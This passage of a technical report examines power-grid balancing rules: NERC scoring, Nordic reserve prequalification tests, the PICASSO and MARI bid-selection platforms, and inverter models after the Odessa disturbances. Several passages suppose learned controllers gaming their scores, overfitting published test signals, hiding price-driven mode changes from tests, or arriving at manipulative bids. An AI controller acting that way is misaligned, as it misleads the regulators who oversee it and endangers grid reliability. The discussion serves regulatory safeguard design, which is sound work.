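An area that normally scores 160% could spend about 25 days a year at −700% and still average 100%. The 30-minute rule prevents it from doing so in one stretch, but a single minute inside the limit restarts the count, as does a minute in which less than half the frequency data is valid.

Average balancing scores can look good even in a quarter with a serious disturbance. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, the average time that balancing authorities in the Western grid spent outside their ACE limits was the lowest on record. In the same quarter, a major loss of generation and load in the Wyoming and South Dakota area made frequency unstable for 12 minutes, ranging from 59.83 to 60.08 Hz. Other indicators on the dashboard showed the disturbance, but a regulator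 who looked only at the balancing scores would have missed it. WECC does not attribute the disturbance to AGC.

Scoring becomes even less reliable when frequency events are rare, because there is less evidence of how a controller behaves during them. Texas had 30 measurable frequency events in 2016 but only 6 in 2025, according to Texas RE, partly because large coal units had retired. WECC has suspended one of its frequency response indicators because there were too few events.

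Regulators could reduce this problem by also scoring the worst minute and worst hour of the year, but they would still have to wait for the failure to happen. A test before the controller enters service could simulate frozen meters, missing data and sudden losses of generation, and check that the controller's commands stay within safe limits.

### Optimising the score

NERC has replaced Control Performance Standard 2, which rewarded the wrong behaviour, with the BAAL. The old standard required an area's average ACE to stay within a fixed limit in 90% of ten-minute periods. An area that generated 200 MW too much for five minutes could cancel the error by generating 200 MW too little for the next five, though both errors disturbed the grid. In the other 10% of periods, the size of the error did not matter. The limit also did not depend on frequency, so an area could have to correct an error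 that was helping its neighbours. The BAAL fixed these faults, but opposite errors can still cancel in Europe's 15-minute averages.

The current rules have other loopholes. NERC describes an area that sells 100 MW for an hour by generating 200 MW for the first half hour and nothing for the second. In normal conditions, the area would score about 160%, the same as a well-run area, because its errors help the frequency about as often as they harm it.

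The electricity marketer Powerex told FERC that the BAAL would let authorities save money by "leaning on the grid". When frequency is close to normal, the limit is so wide that an area can take hundreds of megawatts from its neighbours, and these flows use transmission capacity that other customers have paid for. FERC found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately in the field trial, and western grid staff thought Powerex had greatly overestimated the effect on flows. FERC still considered the risk serious enough to order a study of the first two years. NERC filed the study on 1 October 2018, according to the Electric Reliability Law Blog's *NERC Submits Informational Filing Regarding Reliability Standard BAL-001-2* (2018).

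The objection is stronger for a learned controller. A human operator may avoid relying on neighbours to cover an imbalance, out of habit or professional courtesy, but a controller trained to minimise cost within the BAAL will use any slack that saves money. To prevent this, its developers would have to add a penalty for unscheduled flows or a fixed cap on ACE.

Training a controller to maximise CPS1 causes a different problem, because the score has no upper limit for an area whose errors help correct the frequency. Suppose frequency is 0.01 Hz high and the example area deliberately generates 105 MW too little. That removes half the frequency error and gives the area a score of about 281%, the most it can get here. If four such areas have the same controller and act together, they remove 420 MW, which takes frequency from 0.01 Hz high to 0.01 Hz low, and each area scores about 38%.

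Real controllers would detect the change and respond, but they might then all overcorrect. NERC notes that the CPS1 targets assume areas make largely independent errors, and that the measure becomes less valid as their behaviour coincides. If several authorities bought the same trained controller, their errors would be less independent, and a regulator would not discover this by testing the controller in one area.

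People can also improve a score by changing the data. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, East Kentucky Power Cooperative reported that an employee had overwritten the scheduled exchange during an outage, so that ACE seemed to recover in 12 minutes, within the 15-minute limit, when it had taken 23. A learned controller should therefore have read-only access to the measurements and schedules that determine its score.

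### Penalties after the harm

On 14 February 2008, a short circuit at PacifiCorp's Huntington plant in Utah led to the loss of about 2,800 MW of generation, and about 183 MW of customer load was shed. The case that White & Case list under BAL-002, the recovery standard, is dated December 2011, nearly four years later. A penalty that late may encourage companies to be careful, but it cannot stop a faulty controller from repeating the same error the next day.

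This delay is usually tolerable for conventional AGC because most errors are small and operators can suspend the program. It would usually be tolerable for a learned controller too if its owner limited how far it could move each generator, and scoring would then be a reasonable way to judge its everyday performance. The owner could also start by giving the controller a tenth of the generators on AGC and leaving the rest under the old program. BAL-001-2 requires none of these precautions, so an authority could legally give a new neural network control of every generator on AGC on its first day.

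## Testing reserve providers before they are admitted in Europe

European grid operators buy frequency reserves from power stations, batteries and groups of customers. Control area scores show how well these reserves worked together, but only after they have been used. Each provider therefore has to pass a test, called prequalification, before it may sell reserves.

### From application to admission

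Regulation 2017/1485 sets the procedure in Article 155 for frequency containment reserve (FCR) and in Article 159 for frequency restoration reserves, which include aFRR. The Swedish grid operator lists the time limits in Svenska kraftnät's *What determines how long the application to deliver ancillary services process may take?*

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Grid operator | 8 weeks |
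| Supply missing information | Provider | 4 weeks |
| Assess the application and decide | Grid operator | 3 months after confirming that it is complete |
| Reassess | Provider and grid operator | At least every 5 years, and after relevant changes |

A provider that misses the four-week limit has to start again. If every step takes the full time, admission takes about six months. *Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, the UK's copy of the rules, requires operators to recognise compliance with any requirement they have already verified.

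In the Nordic countries, providers must complete the tests before they formally apply, and the results must be no more than a year old (ENTSO-E, *Technical Requirements for Frequency Containment Reserve Provision in the Nordic Synchronous Area*, 2025). In Finland, the provider also submits the first part of the application form for approval before testing and completes the rest afterwards (Fingrid, *FCR application form*, 2026).

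The application includes the test data, a block diagram of the controller and its settings. The approval states how many megawatts the unit may sell at the operating points tested. After five years, the provider repeats only some of the tests if nothing relevant has changed. The provider must repeat the full procedure after a significant change, such as new settings on a turbine governor.

### The Nordic frequency tests

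The Nordic operators buy one FCR product for normal operation, FCR-N, and two for disturbances, FCR-D upwards and FCR-D downwards. FCR-N works between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz. FCR-D upwards starts at 49.9 Hz and is fully activated at 49.5 Hz, while FCR-D downwards starts at 50.1 Hz and is fully activated at 50.5 Hz.

During a test, the unit stays connected to the grid, but its controller receives an artificial frequency signal. For FCR-N, the signal steps from 50.0 to 49.9 Hz, then to 50.1 Hz and back. Each step lasts at least five minutes, or 15 minutes at the two outer levels in the endurance test. The settled response may be from 5% below to 20% above the value the provider calculated. Too much response is a fault because it can make the frequency oscillate.

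The sequence for FCR-D upwards is faster:

| Injected frequency | Time held | What the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9 to 49.45 Hz and back | About 2 seconds at the lowest point | The unit reduces its output again as frequency recovers |
| 49.5 Hz | 5 minutes, or 15 in the endurance test | Settled output is within −5% and +20% of the calculated value |
| 49.9 to 49.0 Hz, at 0.24 Hz per second | 1 minute | The unit delivers 86% of its full response within 7.5 seconds, and enough energy by then |

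The operators also inject slow waves, with periods from 10 to 300 seconds, to test whether the unit could destabilise the grid. One battery has almost no effect on Nordic frequency, so they calculate what would happen if every provider responded exactly as this unit does. The grid has to remain stable with a margin. This calculation covers the risk that many identical controllers together destabilise the grid, which scoring can miss.

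The calculation is valid only if the unit's response is roughly proportional to the signal. Operators check this by fitting a smooth wave to the measured output, but the limit on how far the output can deviate from the wave is loose. For a unit selling 10 MW of FCR-D, the fitted wave might swing by 2.5 MW either way, and the output could typically differ from it by 1.7 MW and still pass.

### A 10 MW battery

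A 10 MW battery that applies to sell 10 MW of FCR-D upwards should raise its output in proportion to the fall in frequency from 49.9 to 49.5 Hz.

| Frequency | Target response | Range allowed in the stepwise test |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | 2.5 MW | 2.0 to 3.5 MW |
| 49.7 Hz | 5.0 MW | 4.5 to 6.0 MW |
| 49.6 Hz | 7.5 MW | 7.0 to 8.5 MW |
| 49.5 Hz | 10.0 MW | 9.5 to 11.0 MW |

The stepwise test applies to units that switch on and off in blocks, and to those providing "static" FCR-D, a version for units that cannot reduce their output quickly. A battery with continuous control has the same targets, but the ramp test measures its settled output only at 49.5 Hz, where any output from 9.5 to 12 MW passes.

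The fast ramp to 49.0 Hz is harder. One battery might follow the frequency immediately, while another receives its commands three seconds late and then raises its output by 2 MW per second.

| Check | Required | Immediate response | Delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power after 7.5 seconds | At least 8.6 MW | 10 MW | 9 MW |
| Energy delivered by then | At least 32 MW-seconds | 67 MW-seconds | 20 MW-seconds |
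| Settled output at 49.5 Hz | 9.5 to 12 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The delayed battery has enough power after 7.5 seconds but has delivered too little energy by then. Its owner could apply to sell less capacity. The energy rule would allow 20.25 / 3.2, or about 6.3 MW, but the owner normally can't reduce the capacity below 75% of the original figure. The battery therefore fails unless its grid operator agrees to a larger reduction.

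### When the battery runs low

FCR has to continue for as long as the frequency deviation lasts, but a battery may be unable to sustain it that long. The Nordic rules class a unit as having limited energy if it cannot sustain full output for two hours. Such a unit must sustain FCR-N for an hour in each direction, and FCR-D for 20 minutes. According to Svenska kraftnät's *What is the minimum duration that FCR should be delivered*, this means that each megawatt of FCR-N sold requires 2 MWh of storage, half full at the start.

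The battery also has to keep some power free for recharging, so it can sell less than its rating in some products.

| Product | Most a 10 MW battery can sell | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| FCR-N | 7.5 MW | 14.9 MWh, half full |
| FCR-D upwards only | 10 MW | 3.3 MWh, charged |
| FCR-D in both directions | 8.3 MW each way | 2.8 MWh charged and 2.8 MWh empty |

While frequency is normal, the battery shifts its output slightly to restore its charge. If it has less than five minutes of charge left during a long disturbance, it gradually moves its reference frequency towards the measured one. The response then fades over about five minutes, because a sudden stop would disturb the grid again. From that point the battery no longer counts as available. The operators also test all of this, which takes nearly three hours in their example for FCR-N.

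Continental Europe has not settled how long a battery must be able to run at full output. Until it does, the requirement is 15 minutes, or a longer period of up to 30 minutes that each grid operator can choose, according to a proposal by All CE TSOs, the continental grid operators acting jointly.

ACER's *Decision No 01/2026* (2026) describes a disagreement about when the minimum delivery period for reserves begins. EU law counts from the start of the "alert state", which a frequency deviation of 50 to 100 millihertz triggers only after 15 minutes. But batteries start to drain at 50 millihertz. A steady deviation just below 100 millihertz calls for about half the full response, so a 10 MW battery could lose 1.25 MWh before the period begins. If the minimum period were 15 minutes, the battery would need 3.75 MWh instead of 2.5 MWh.

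The operators' proposal was due in October 2021. Regulators rejected the analysis in the first version, received a new proposal in June 2025 and still could not agree. On 7 July 2026 they referred the question to ACER (2026), which intends to decide within six months.

### Following an aFRR setpoint

An aFRR provider follows a power setpoint from the grid operator instead of measuring frequency itself. It must deliver the full amount within five minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions*. The platforms that select bids across borders do not harmonise prequalification, so the test profile and the permitted band can differ between countries.

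For example, an operator might raise a 10 MW unit's setpoint from zero to full output, hold it there for 15 minutes and return it to zero. The lower edge of the permitted band could rise by 2 MW a minute to 9.5 MW, with the upper edge at 10.5 MW. A unit that stayed at zero for four minutes and then jumped to 10 MW would meet the five-minute limit but fall outside the band.

ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Document to All TSOs' proposal for the implementation framework* (2018) simulated activation times of 5 and 7.5 minutes. Control errors were smaller than past errors at 5 minutes and larger at 7.5 minutes. The result depended heavily on how much faster providers responded than the rules required. Training a controller to minimise cost could remove this extra speed even if every unit still passed its test, and the same could happen with load shedding.

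### Pools of small units

Svenska kraftnät's *Prequalification* explains that EU law distinguishes a unit, which has one connection point, from a group, which has several. A presentation by ACER shows that some operators prequalify units or groups, while others prequalify a provider's whole portfolio. In the Nordic countries, the requirements apply to the group as a whole, so it can pass even if some of its members would fail alone.

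Retesting the whole group for every new home battery would be impractical, so the Nordic operators can approve a type of unit if the units are practically identical and each supplies no more than 100 kW. The provider may then add units of that type without another test, as long as the added capacity does not exceed 25% of the original capacity or 1 MW, whichever is higher, and never exceeds 3 MW. An 8 MW pool can grow to 10 MW, and a 20 MW pool to 23 MW.

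Type approval makes sense when every unit runs the same fixed program. But if each battery's controller keeps learning from its own household, units that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a year later.

Many pools depend on a central computer. The Nordic rules require its functions to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of failure a year. The provider needs a backup or local control where feasible. No single point of failure may normally affect more than 70 MW of one product in either direction. Operators should also apply that limit to a trained neural network, because ten 50 MW pools using the same weights would make the same errors.

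### Monitoring delivery

After admission, Nordic providers record power and frequency at least once a second, along with their available capacity and delivered reserve. They must keep the data for at least 14 days and hand it over within five working days of a request. Operators can also require live data. If a pool that has added units performs worse than it did when tested, the operator can order a new test.

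The operator has to calculate the delivered reserve by comparing measured power with a baseline, the power the unit would have produced or used without the frequency response, because it cannot measure the reserve directly. A battery with a fixed schedule has an obvious baseline, but a pool of heat pumps needs a forecast. If the forecast is 12 MW and the pool uses 8 MW, the provider appears to have delivered 4 MW. If the pool would have used 9 MW anyway, it delivered 1 MW. The operator approves the forecasting method, and should be especially careful if the same learned system controls the pool and calculates the baseline.

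Fourteen days of readings is about 1.2 million samples, far more evidence than the admission test provides. But nearly all of them come from ordinary conditions, as with yearly scores, so they provide very little evidence about the response at 49.5 Hz. Two weeks is also short if nobody notices a problem immediately.

### The network code on demand response

A planned EU code would make these markets easier for small resources to enter. ACER's *New network code demand response will further advance energy transition* lists simpler prequalification, product verification and a national system for managing participation. Product verification generally means judging a resource by what it delivers in service. ENTSO-E (2024) proposed amendments to the prequalification articles for all the main reserve types.

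ACER sent its final proposal to the European Commission on 7 March 2025, according to its *Public consultation on the draft network code on demand response* (2024). *From fragmentation to coordination* reports that adoption was still pending in June 2026, and the current consolidated text of the Commission's regulation in the EU's law database is still dated March 2021. Providers should therefore follow the existing procedure and deadlines.

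Lighter entry checks are reasonable for a few hundred water heaters with thermostats, but for a learned controller they would remove evidence at admission, when the operator knows least about how the controller behaves.

### A provider with a learned controller

The frequency tests don't require access to the code, so they would work unchanged on a learned controller. But the block diagram in the application might explain little about how such a controller works, because it could show the neural network as a single box.

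The main weakness of these tests is that they cover few operating situations. ENTSO-E states that testing every situation is impossible and requires tests in four, at high and low output, each with a strong and a weak response setting. A battery that uses only one setting may need testing in only one situation, because operators know that a battery's output level rarely affects its response. That knowledge is about batteries and conventional controllers, so an operator should not grant the exemption to a learned controller without evidence that it behaves the same way.

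The Nordic rules require tests of every set of controller parameters the provider can switch on. They also allow a special fast mode after a disturbance, provided that it ends within ten seconds and the test record shows when it was active. A learned controller may in effect change modes without producing any label that the test could record. Suppose it uses electricity prices as well as frequency. In a test at midday, it delivers all 10 MW of its reserve. On an evening with very high prices, it sells 4 MW in the energy market and has only 6 MW left when frequency falls. This breaks the rule that a unit must keep enough capacity free for every reserve it has sold, but the midday test would not reveal it.

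Weather can have a similar effect. A controller for a pool of heat pumps might pass its test in January, when most of the pumps are running, but have too few to switch off in May. The rules require test results to represent all foreseeable conditions, but one series of tests cannot easily do that for a controller that uses forecasts.

Operators already replace the real frequency with an artificial signal during tests, and they could do the same with prices, weather forecasts and reported battery charge. Four price levels, four types of weather and five levels of charge make 80 combinations. The FCR-D sequence takes 27.5 minutes, so running it for every combination would take about 37 hours. Operators should keep some of the frequency signals unpublished, because a developer can train a controller on the published ones until it follows them perfectly.

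A provider can avoid most of this by dividing the work between the learned program and a conventional controller. The learned program would decide when to charge and how much reserve to offer, and the controller would set the battery's power based on the measured frequency. A separate check would reject any schedule that left too little power or energy for the reserve already sold. The existing tests would then cover the controller, which has to act within seconds, and the provider could retrain the learned program without changing how the battery responds to frequency.

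## Approving the algorithms that activate balancing energy across European borders

Once a European reserve provider has passed its tests, software determines when to use it. Two platforms select providers' bids across national borders. PICASSO handles automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR), and MARI handles reserve that grid operators activate by separate request. Before either platform could run, the EU energy agency ACER had to approve a framework for how it works. Approving that framework is closer to approving a learned controller's reward function than anything in PRC-012-2 is.

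### What each platform decides without a person

PICASSO went live on 1 June 2022. It runs every four seconds, or about 7.9 million times a year. Each run selects which bids to use, calculates how much balancing power should cross each border and sets the price, without a person approving any of these decisions.

According to APG, the Austrian grid operator, each national operator still decides how much reserve its area needs, tests the providers, and buys and activates the reserve.

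MARI followed on 5 October 2022, with the four German operators and the Czech one as its first users. ENTSO-E's *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* contrasts PICASSO's continuous communication with MARI's individual activation requests. A national operator decides how much manual reserve to request, so a person may start the process, but MARI's software selects the bids that will supply it, which may come from power stations in another country.

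### PICASSO's inputs, objectives and limits

PICASSO's inputs are each area's aFRR demand, the bids and the border limits. An area's demand is the reserve it is already using plus its remaining area control error, leaving out planned exchanges with other areas. Each bid has a volume and a price. The border limits are the capacity that earlier electricity markets have left unused.

The operators published the algorithm in ENTSO-E's *aFRR & IN Optimisation Mathematical Description for Publication* (2022), which ranks eight objectives.

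| Priority | Objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | Meet as much of each area's demand as possible |
| 2 | Maximise economic surplus, which favours cheap bids |
| 3 | Share any shortage in proportion to set targets |
| 4 | Use as little border capacity as possible |
| 5 | Spread flows equally over parallel routes |
| 6 | Minimise estimated physical flows (switched off) |
| 7 | Keep border flows close to their targets |
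| 8 | Keep physical flows close to their targets (switched off) |

The lower objectives mostly break ties. If two bids in different countries have the same price, the fourth objective favours the one that needs less border capacity. Without such rules, several answers could be equally good, and two runs on the same inputs might select different providers.

The program combines the objectives by giving each a weight. In simplified form, it solves:

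maximise Σ w · (demand met) − Σ price · (bid volume used) − Σ c · (border flow)

The weight w has to be higher than any bid price so that meeting demand remains the first objective. Otherwise the program would leave demand unmet whenever the price of the last bid exceeded w. The weight c has to be small enough that the program never rejects a cheaper bid to save border capacity.

The program may not use more of a bid than the provider offered, or exceed the limit on any border. Some limits apply to a group of borders, such as all those around one area. The program estimates how power will flow through the grid, but uses the estimate only for monitoring. An exchange can therefore stay within every border limit and still overload a line, so operators need other ways to keep lines within their ratings.

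Opposite demands always cancel first, which operators call netting. They do so even when an upward bid in one area is cheaper than a downward bid in another, so that using both would earn a surplus. The operators ruled out such trades mainly because the two providers might respond at different speeds and create a new imbalance. Allowing them would also have made the algorithm more complex.

Each cycle has three rounds. The first nets demand and selects bids among the areas on PICASSO. The second nets demand among all areas in the wider netting scheme, using the border capacity that remains. The third selects bids again with what is left after the second. The program then calculates prices.

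In a shortage, PICASSO first meets the demand of areas that have enough bids of their own. In ENTSO-E's example, four areas need 450 MW in total but have bids for only 350 MW. Two could meet their own demand, so PICASSO meets it in full. The other two would be 50 MW and 100 MW short by themselves, but sharing the first two areas' spare bids reduces their shortfalls to about 33 MW and 67 MW.

### Two areas and a 50 MW border

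Suppose area A needs 100 MW of upward reserve and area B has a surplus of 40 MW. The border can carry 50 MW from B to A. Providers in B offer 30 MW at €60 per MWh, and providers in A offer 60 MW at €90.

| Source of A's 100 MW | Amount | Why no more |
|---|---|---|
| B's surplus, by netting | 40 MW | B has no further surplus |
| B's €60 bid | 10 MW of 30 MW | The border is full |
| A's €90 bid | 50 MW of 60 MW | A's demand is met |

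PICASSO sends each area a correction, here −50 MW for A and +50 MW for B, rather than sending orders to power stations. A's load-frequency controller adds the correction to A's demand of 100 MW and activates 50 MW. B's controller adds the correction to B's demand of −40 MW and activates 10 MW upwards.

Because the cross-border capacity is fully used, each area has its own price, €90 in A and €60 in B. An outsider with the inputs could confirm that this is the cheapest possible result, since replacing another megawatt of A's bid with B's would save €30 an hour but exceed that capacity.

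If the platform failed and the corrections stopped, the controllers could keep using bids from their own areas. A would use all 60 MW it has and stay 40 MW short, and B would have to reduce its own generation by 40 MW. The two areas would waste energy and A's error would last longer, but neither would lose its automatic control. This fallback depends on each area having enough reserve of its own, and therefore on how much the national operators buy.

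An operator can also choose to stay separate. ENTSO-E's *Manually Activated Reserves Initiative* lists the Bulgarian operator, ESO, as working in "island mode" in February 2026, meaning that it was technically ready for MARI but sent it no bids or demands.

### How the framework became law

The EU's 2017 regulation on electricity balancing requires both platforms. All the grid operators jointly propose an implementation framework, which regulators approve or amend. National regulators could have decided on the MARI proposal together, but on 24 July 2019 they referred it to ACER. ACER decided on it six months later and gave the operators 30 months to build the platform, a deadline they missed by about ten weeks. Later amendments went straight to ACER, which has six months to decide.

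ENTSO-E (2025) lists the first three decisions on PICASSO's framework in the table.

| ACER decision | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 02/2020 | 24 January 2020 | Set the original framework |
| 15/2022 | 30 September 2022 | Amended it, along with the frameworks for manual reserve and netting |
| 8/2024 | 5 July 2024 | Let operators put a price limit on part of their demand |
| 12/2026 and 13/2026 | 2026 | Brought national rules for admitting providers to PICASSO and MARI closer together |

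The framework prescribes, among other things, the order of the three rounds. The operators write the software and publish a description of it, with new versions in August 2024, November 2024 and May 2025. Neither the framework's approval nor the public description proves that the software follows the framework or matches the description, so someone has to rerun real cycles and compare the results.

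The latest decisions came from proposals that ACER received on 18 December 2025. ACER's *Public consultation on the amendment to the implementation frameworks* (2026) gave 18 June 2026 as the decision date. ACER's *Individual Decisions* dates Decision 11/2026 to 22 July, so ACER probably decided more than a month late.

The proposals dealt with providers' terms and the process for amending the frameworks, not with how the platforms choose bids. ACER approved them with changes, and national operators may now offer providers up to three routes to admission: an activation test, checks on delivery after the provider starts work, or a fast-track process. National regulators must approve the choice. Operators have six months to propose new national terms, then 24 months from approval to apply them.

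Checking delivery afterwards makes entry easier for small providers, which was ACER's aim. National regulators could still require an activation test for providers with machine-learned controllers.

### Extreme prices

Expensive bids can set the price because meeting demand comes before saving money. Suppose A's providers offer 30 MW at €90 and 30 MW at €5,000, instead of 60 MW at €90. A still needs 50 MW from them, so PICASSO selects 20 MW of the expensive bid. Under the 2022 rules, the price for all of A becomes €5,000. A's providers would earn €62,500 over a quarter of an hour (50 MW × 0.25 h × €5,000/MWh).

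The 2022 pricing rule also made prices spike when the expensive bid wasn't used. PICASSO selects bids for the whole demand at once, but an area's controller raises its output gradually. In the first seconds, A's controller might activate only 25 MW, all from the €90 bid, while the price was already €5,000.

In February 2024 the operators proposed to ACER that the technical price limit be cut from €99,999 to €15,000 per MWh after July 2026, with a cap of €10,000 until then, according to Agence Europe's *ACER will examine proposed changes to improve efficiency of European energy balancing*. They also proposed a new pricing method, described in ACER's *Pricing Methodology Explanatory document*, in which the price follows the volume each area's controller has requested, up to the volume PICASSO selected. In the example, the price would stay at €90 until the controller called for more than 30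 MW.

The other change was price-based demand, which the framework calls elastic demand. An operator divides its demand into a part that PICASSO must try to meet at any price and a part with a price limit. If A's operator sets a limit of €1,000 on 20 MW of its 100 MW, PICASSO leaves those 20 MW unmet. The price in A is then €90, and A's providers earn €675 in the quarter-hour instead of €62,500.

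A remains 20 MW out of balance, so the saving reduces frequency quality. ACER's *aFRR IF Explanatory document* argues that this is acceptable as long as quality stays good enough, since operators have no duty to "overperform" at any cost. The framework also requires a minimum level of demand without a price limit. In its response to ACER's consultation, reproduced in ACER (2024), the Italian energy company Edison supported the change because operators may have cheaper resources than the last aFRR bid. Edison wanted each operator to consult on and publish its approach, and the national regulator to monitor it. Poland's grid operator, PSE, published its rules in *Operational rules of elastic aFRR demand mechanism in Polish LFC area* (2026).

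In the simplified formula, a price limit appears as a lower weight w on part of the demand. Setting the limit is the same kind of choice as setting the penalty for a voltage collapse in a learned controller's reward function.

### Italy's exit and the German fault

The Italian operator, Terna, joined PICASSO in July 2023 but suspended its participation, probably because of extreme prices, five weeks after the operators had asked for the price changes. The notices in ENTSO-E's *PICASSO* date the suspension to 13 March 2024 and the reconnection to 5 December 2025. By then both changes had been in force for more than a year. Cassano (2026), in *Mercato elettrico, l'Italia entra in MARI*, reported on 23 November 2026 that Terna was also due to join MARI two days later.

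Terna could leave because it had kept its own controller and providers. A country that had closed down its national arrangements would have had to keep accepting the platform's results for the five months ACER took to consider the amendments.

The German fault arose in procurement, the purchase of reserve that national operators carry out before PICASSO runs. ENTSO-E listed it on 27 November 2025 in a notice titled "German TSOs Bug Procurement". ACER's approval of the optimisation algorithm could not prevent such a fault, even if the algorithm were perfect, because PICASSO can choose only among the bids it receives. A review of a learned optimiser would likewise have to cover the software that supplies its inputs.

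### A bid that was not supposed to win

Providers can also supply misleading inputs on purpose. In March 2025 the Estonian company Futugrid sold reserve capacity, which obliged it to offer balancing energy the next day. It offered to take 1 MW off the grid for 15 minutes at −€9,999 per MWh, which meant the grid operator would pay it €9,999 for each MWh it took. Futugrid expected nobody to use such an expensive bid, but the bid was activated and set the price for the whole period.

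Futugrid's quarter of a megawatt-hour was worth only about €2,500, but the same price applied to other providers. Estonia's competition authority fined the company €16,000 for market manipulation. ACER said the decision could still be appealed.

The authority based its finding on Futugrid's purpose in pricing the bid, which was to avoid activation. Purpose would be harder to establish for a learned bidding program, because a program rewarded for capacity payments and penalised for using the battery could arrive at the same bid without anyone at the company intending it. A regulator could avoid arguing about intent by requiring the company to justify any bid far above its costs.

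### Could a learned optimiser get the same approval?

PICASSO's program searches for the best answer to the problem that the grid operators published, so the published objective largely determines the result. The developers of a neural network trained to do this job could publish its objective just as easily, but that objective would describe what training rewarded, and the network's choices may fall short of it.

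Suppose a network handled the two-area example and took 5 MW from B's bid and 55 MW from A's. This would meet all the demand and respect the border limit, but it would cost €150 an hour more than necessary, or about €1.3 million if the error lasted all year. The provider in B could fairly ask why it had sold 5 MW less than the border allowed. With PICASSO, the operators would have to find the rule or fault responsible, but with a network they might be able to say only that its weights produced that answer.

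Logging would work for either kind of program. If operators keep the demands, bids, limits and software version for each cycle, they can rerun the cycle, and a neural network with frozen weights will normally repeat its answer. A rerun of PICASSO can also show whether the answer was right, while a rerun of the neural network shows only that nobody has altered the record or the weights.

The operators must also publish performance indicators for each platform at least once a year and report them to regulators. This duty could apply unchanged to a learned optimiser, but regulators would learn little from a yearly total about how well it chose. ENTSO-E's *Balancing Market Dashboard* puts the welfare gains from integrating the balancing markets at more than €1.9 billion in 2025. A regulator could not tell from that figure alone whether a worse optimiser had raised costs by 3%, as in the example.

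Using a neural network would also make the rules harder to amend. When ACER allowed price limits on demand, the operators could add a term to the formula, and anyone could work out its effect. A neural network would need retraining, which might also change its choices in areas that set no price limit. ACER would then be approving an amendment without knowing all its effects.

The law could instead treat the network as one way of finding an answer. The framework would state the objective and the limits, as it does now, and would add the largest permitted gap between the cost of the network's answer and the lowest achievable cost. A conventional program would check every answer before any area received its correction. In the example, the best answer costs €5,100 an hour and the network's answer costs €5,250, so it would fail a 1% tolerance.

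PICASSO would gain little from this, because its conventional program already finishes within four seconds. A network might be more useful if the operators switched on limits on physical flows across the European grid and the problem became too large to solve in time. The checking program would then have to estimate the lowest achievable cost without solving the full problem, and the 1% tolerance would be only as reliable as that estimate.

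## Obtaining models of controls that vendors keep secret

The companies that make inverters rarely publish their control code, unlike PICASSO's operators, who publish its algorithm. An inverter is the electronic device that connects a solar plant, a battery or a modern wind turbine to the grid. Engineers call such plants inverter-based resources (IBRs). When a short circuit pulls the voltage down, the inverter's software determines whether the plant stays connected.

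Planners simulate faults to learn beforehand whether the grid would survive them, using a grid model that combines thousands of component models. If a plant's model omits a setting that disconnects the plant, the simulated grid may survive a fault that would black out the real one.

Manufacturers keep the code secret because competitors could copy it. The plant's owner usually has no readable copy, so a planner who asks the owner for a model depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) reports that companies in Texas have found this cooperation hard to get, especially for older plants.

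### What each kind of model shows

| Model | Where it comes from | What a planner can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic library model | A published standard model, with settings filled in for the plant | Every equation and setting | Leaves out features peculiar to one manufacturer |
| User-defined model | Written for particular equipment, often by its manufacturer | Everything if the source code is included, otherwise mainly inputs and outputs | May conflict with other models |
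| Real-code model | The inverter's own control program, compiled into a sealed file | Inputs, outputs and any settings left adjustable | Slow to simulate, and outsiders cannot read or repair it |

A simulator runs a real-code model by passing it voltages and currents and receiving the inverter's response. PNNL describes work by two engineering bodies, IEEE and CIGRE, on a common interface for these sealed files. Idaho Power's *Electromagnetic Transient (EMT) Model Requirements* already requires the actual hardware code for most control and protection features, and it requires that users be able to change any operating mode that needs adjusting for the local grid.

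The type of simulation matters as much as the model. Most grid studies use positive-sequence simulation, which treats the three phases as balanced and advances about a quarter of a cycle (4 milliseconds) at a time. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage wave in each phase in steps of millionths of a second. If an inverter trips on a voltage spike lasting one millisecond, only an EMT simulation can show it. But EMT simulation is so slow that engineers mostly use it for one plant or a small group.

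### The Odessa disturbances

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit on one phase. A breaker cleared it within three cycles, and the voltage recovered almost at once. The station lost 192 MW. NERC and Texas RE found that solar plants as far as 200 miles away lost another 1,112 MW and wind plants 36 MW, bringing the total loss to 1,340 MW. The solar and wind plants' own protection and controls had reduced their output; the fault had not disconnected any of them.

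A smaller event followed on 26 June 2021. The largest came on 4 June 2022, when another routine fault near Odessa led to the loss of 2,555 MW, including some conventional generation. Frequency fell to 59.7 Hz, according to FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (Order No. 901, 2023). Texas starts shedding load at 59.3 Hz, so customers stayed connected, but the loss was close to 2,750 MW, which NERC uses as the largest loss Texas should be able to withstand.

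Some of the inverters in 2021 tripped on overvoltage lasting less than one cycle. Others tripped because their phase-locked loop, the software that keeps an inverter in step with the grid's voltage wave, lost track of the wave. NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of inverter trips in this and earlier events. Positive-sequence simulation can accurately represent only one of them, a sudden jump in phase, while EMT simulation can represent eight.

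Even so, neither the EMT models nor the positive-sequence models had revealed the trips that several solar plants experienced on 9 May. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected plants and positive-sequence models for all 18, and its standard tests apply high voltages and phase jumps to each model. The manufacturers had hard-coded protective limits into the inverters and apparently left them out of the models. ERCOT had tightened its checks in 2020 and 2021, but the new rules did not apply to plants already connected.

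NERC had published guidelines covering many of these problems. Most owners knew about the guidelines but did not follow them. The problem also extended beyond Texas. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024) counts ten large disturbances since 2016, with nearly 15,000 MW of unexpected lost output in total, and lists poor models and studies as contributing causes.

### Generic or detailed models: the dispute in Order No. 901

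In October 2023, FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards for IBRs on data sharing, model validation, grid studies and performance. FERC had proposed requiring generic library models. NERC objected that these may not fully represent how an IBR behaves, and recommended collecting a generic model, a user-defined model and an EMT model of each plant, and a report comparing them. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, supported FERC's proposal because it had found that user-defined models could conflict with one another.

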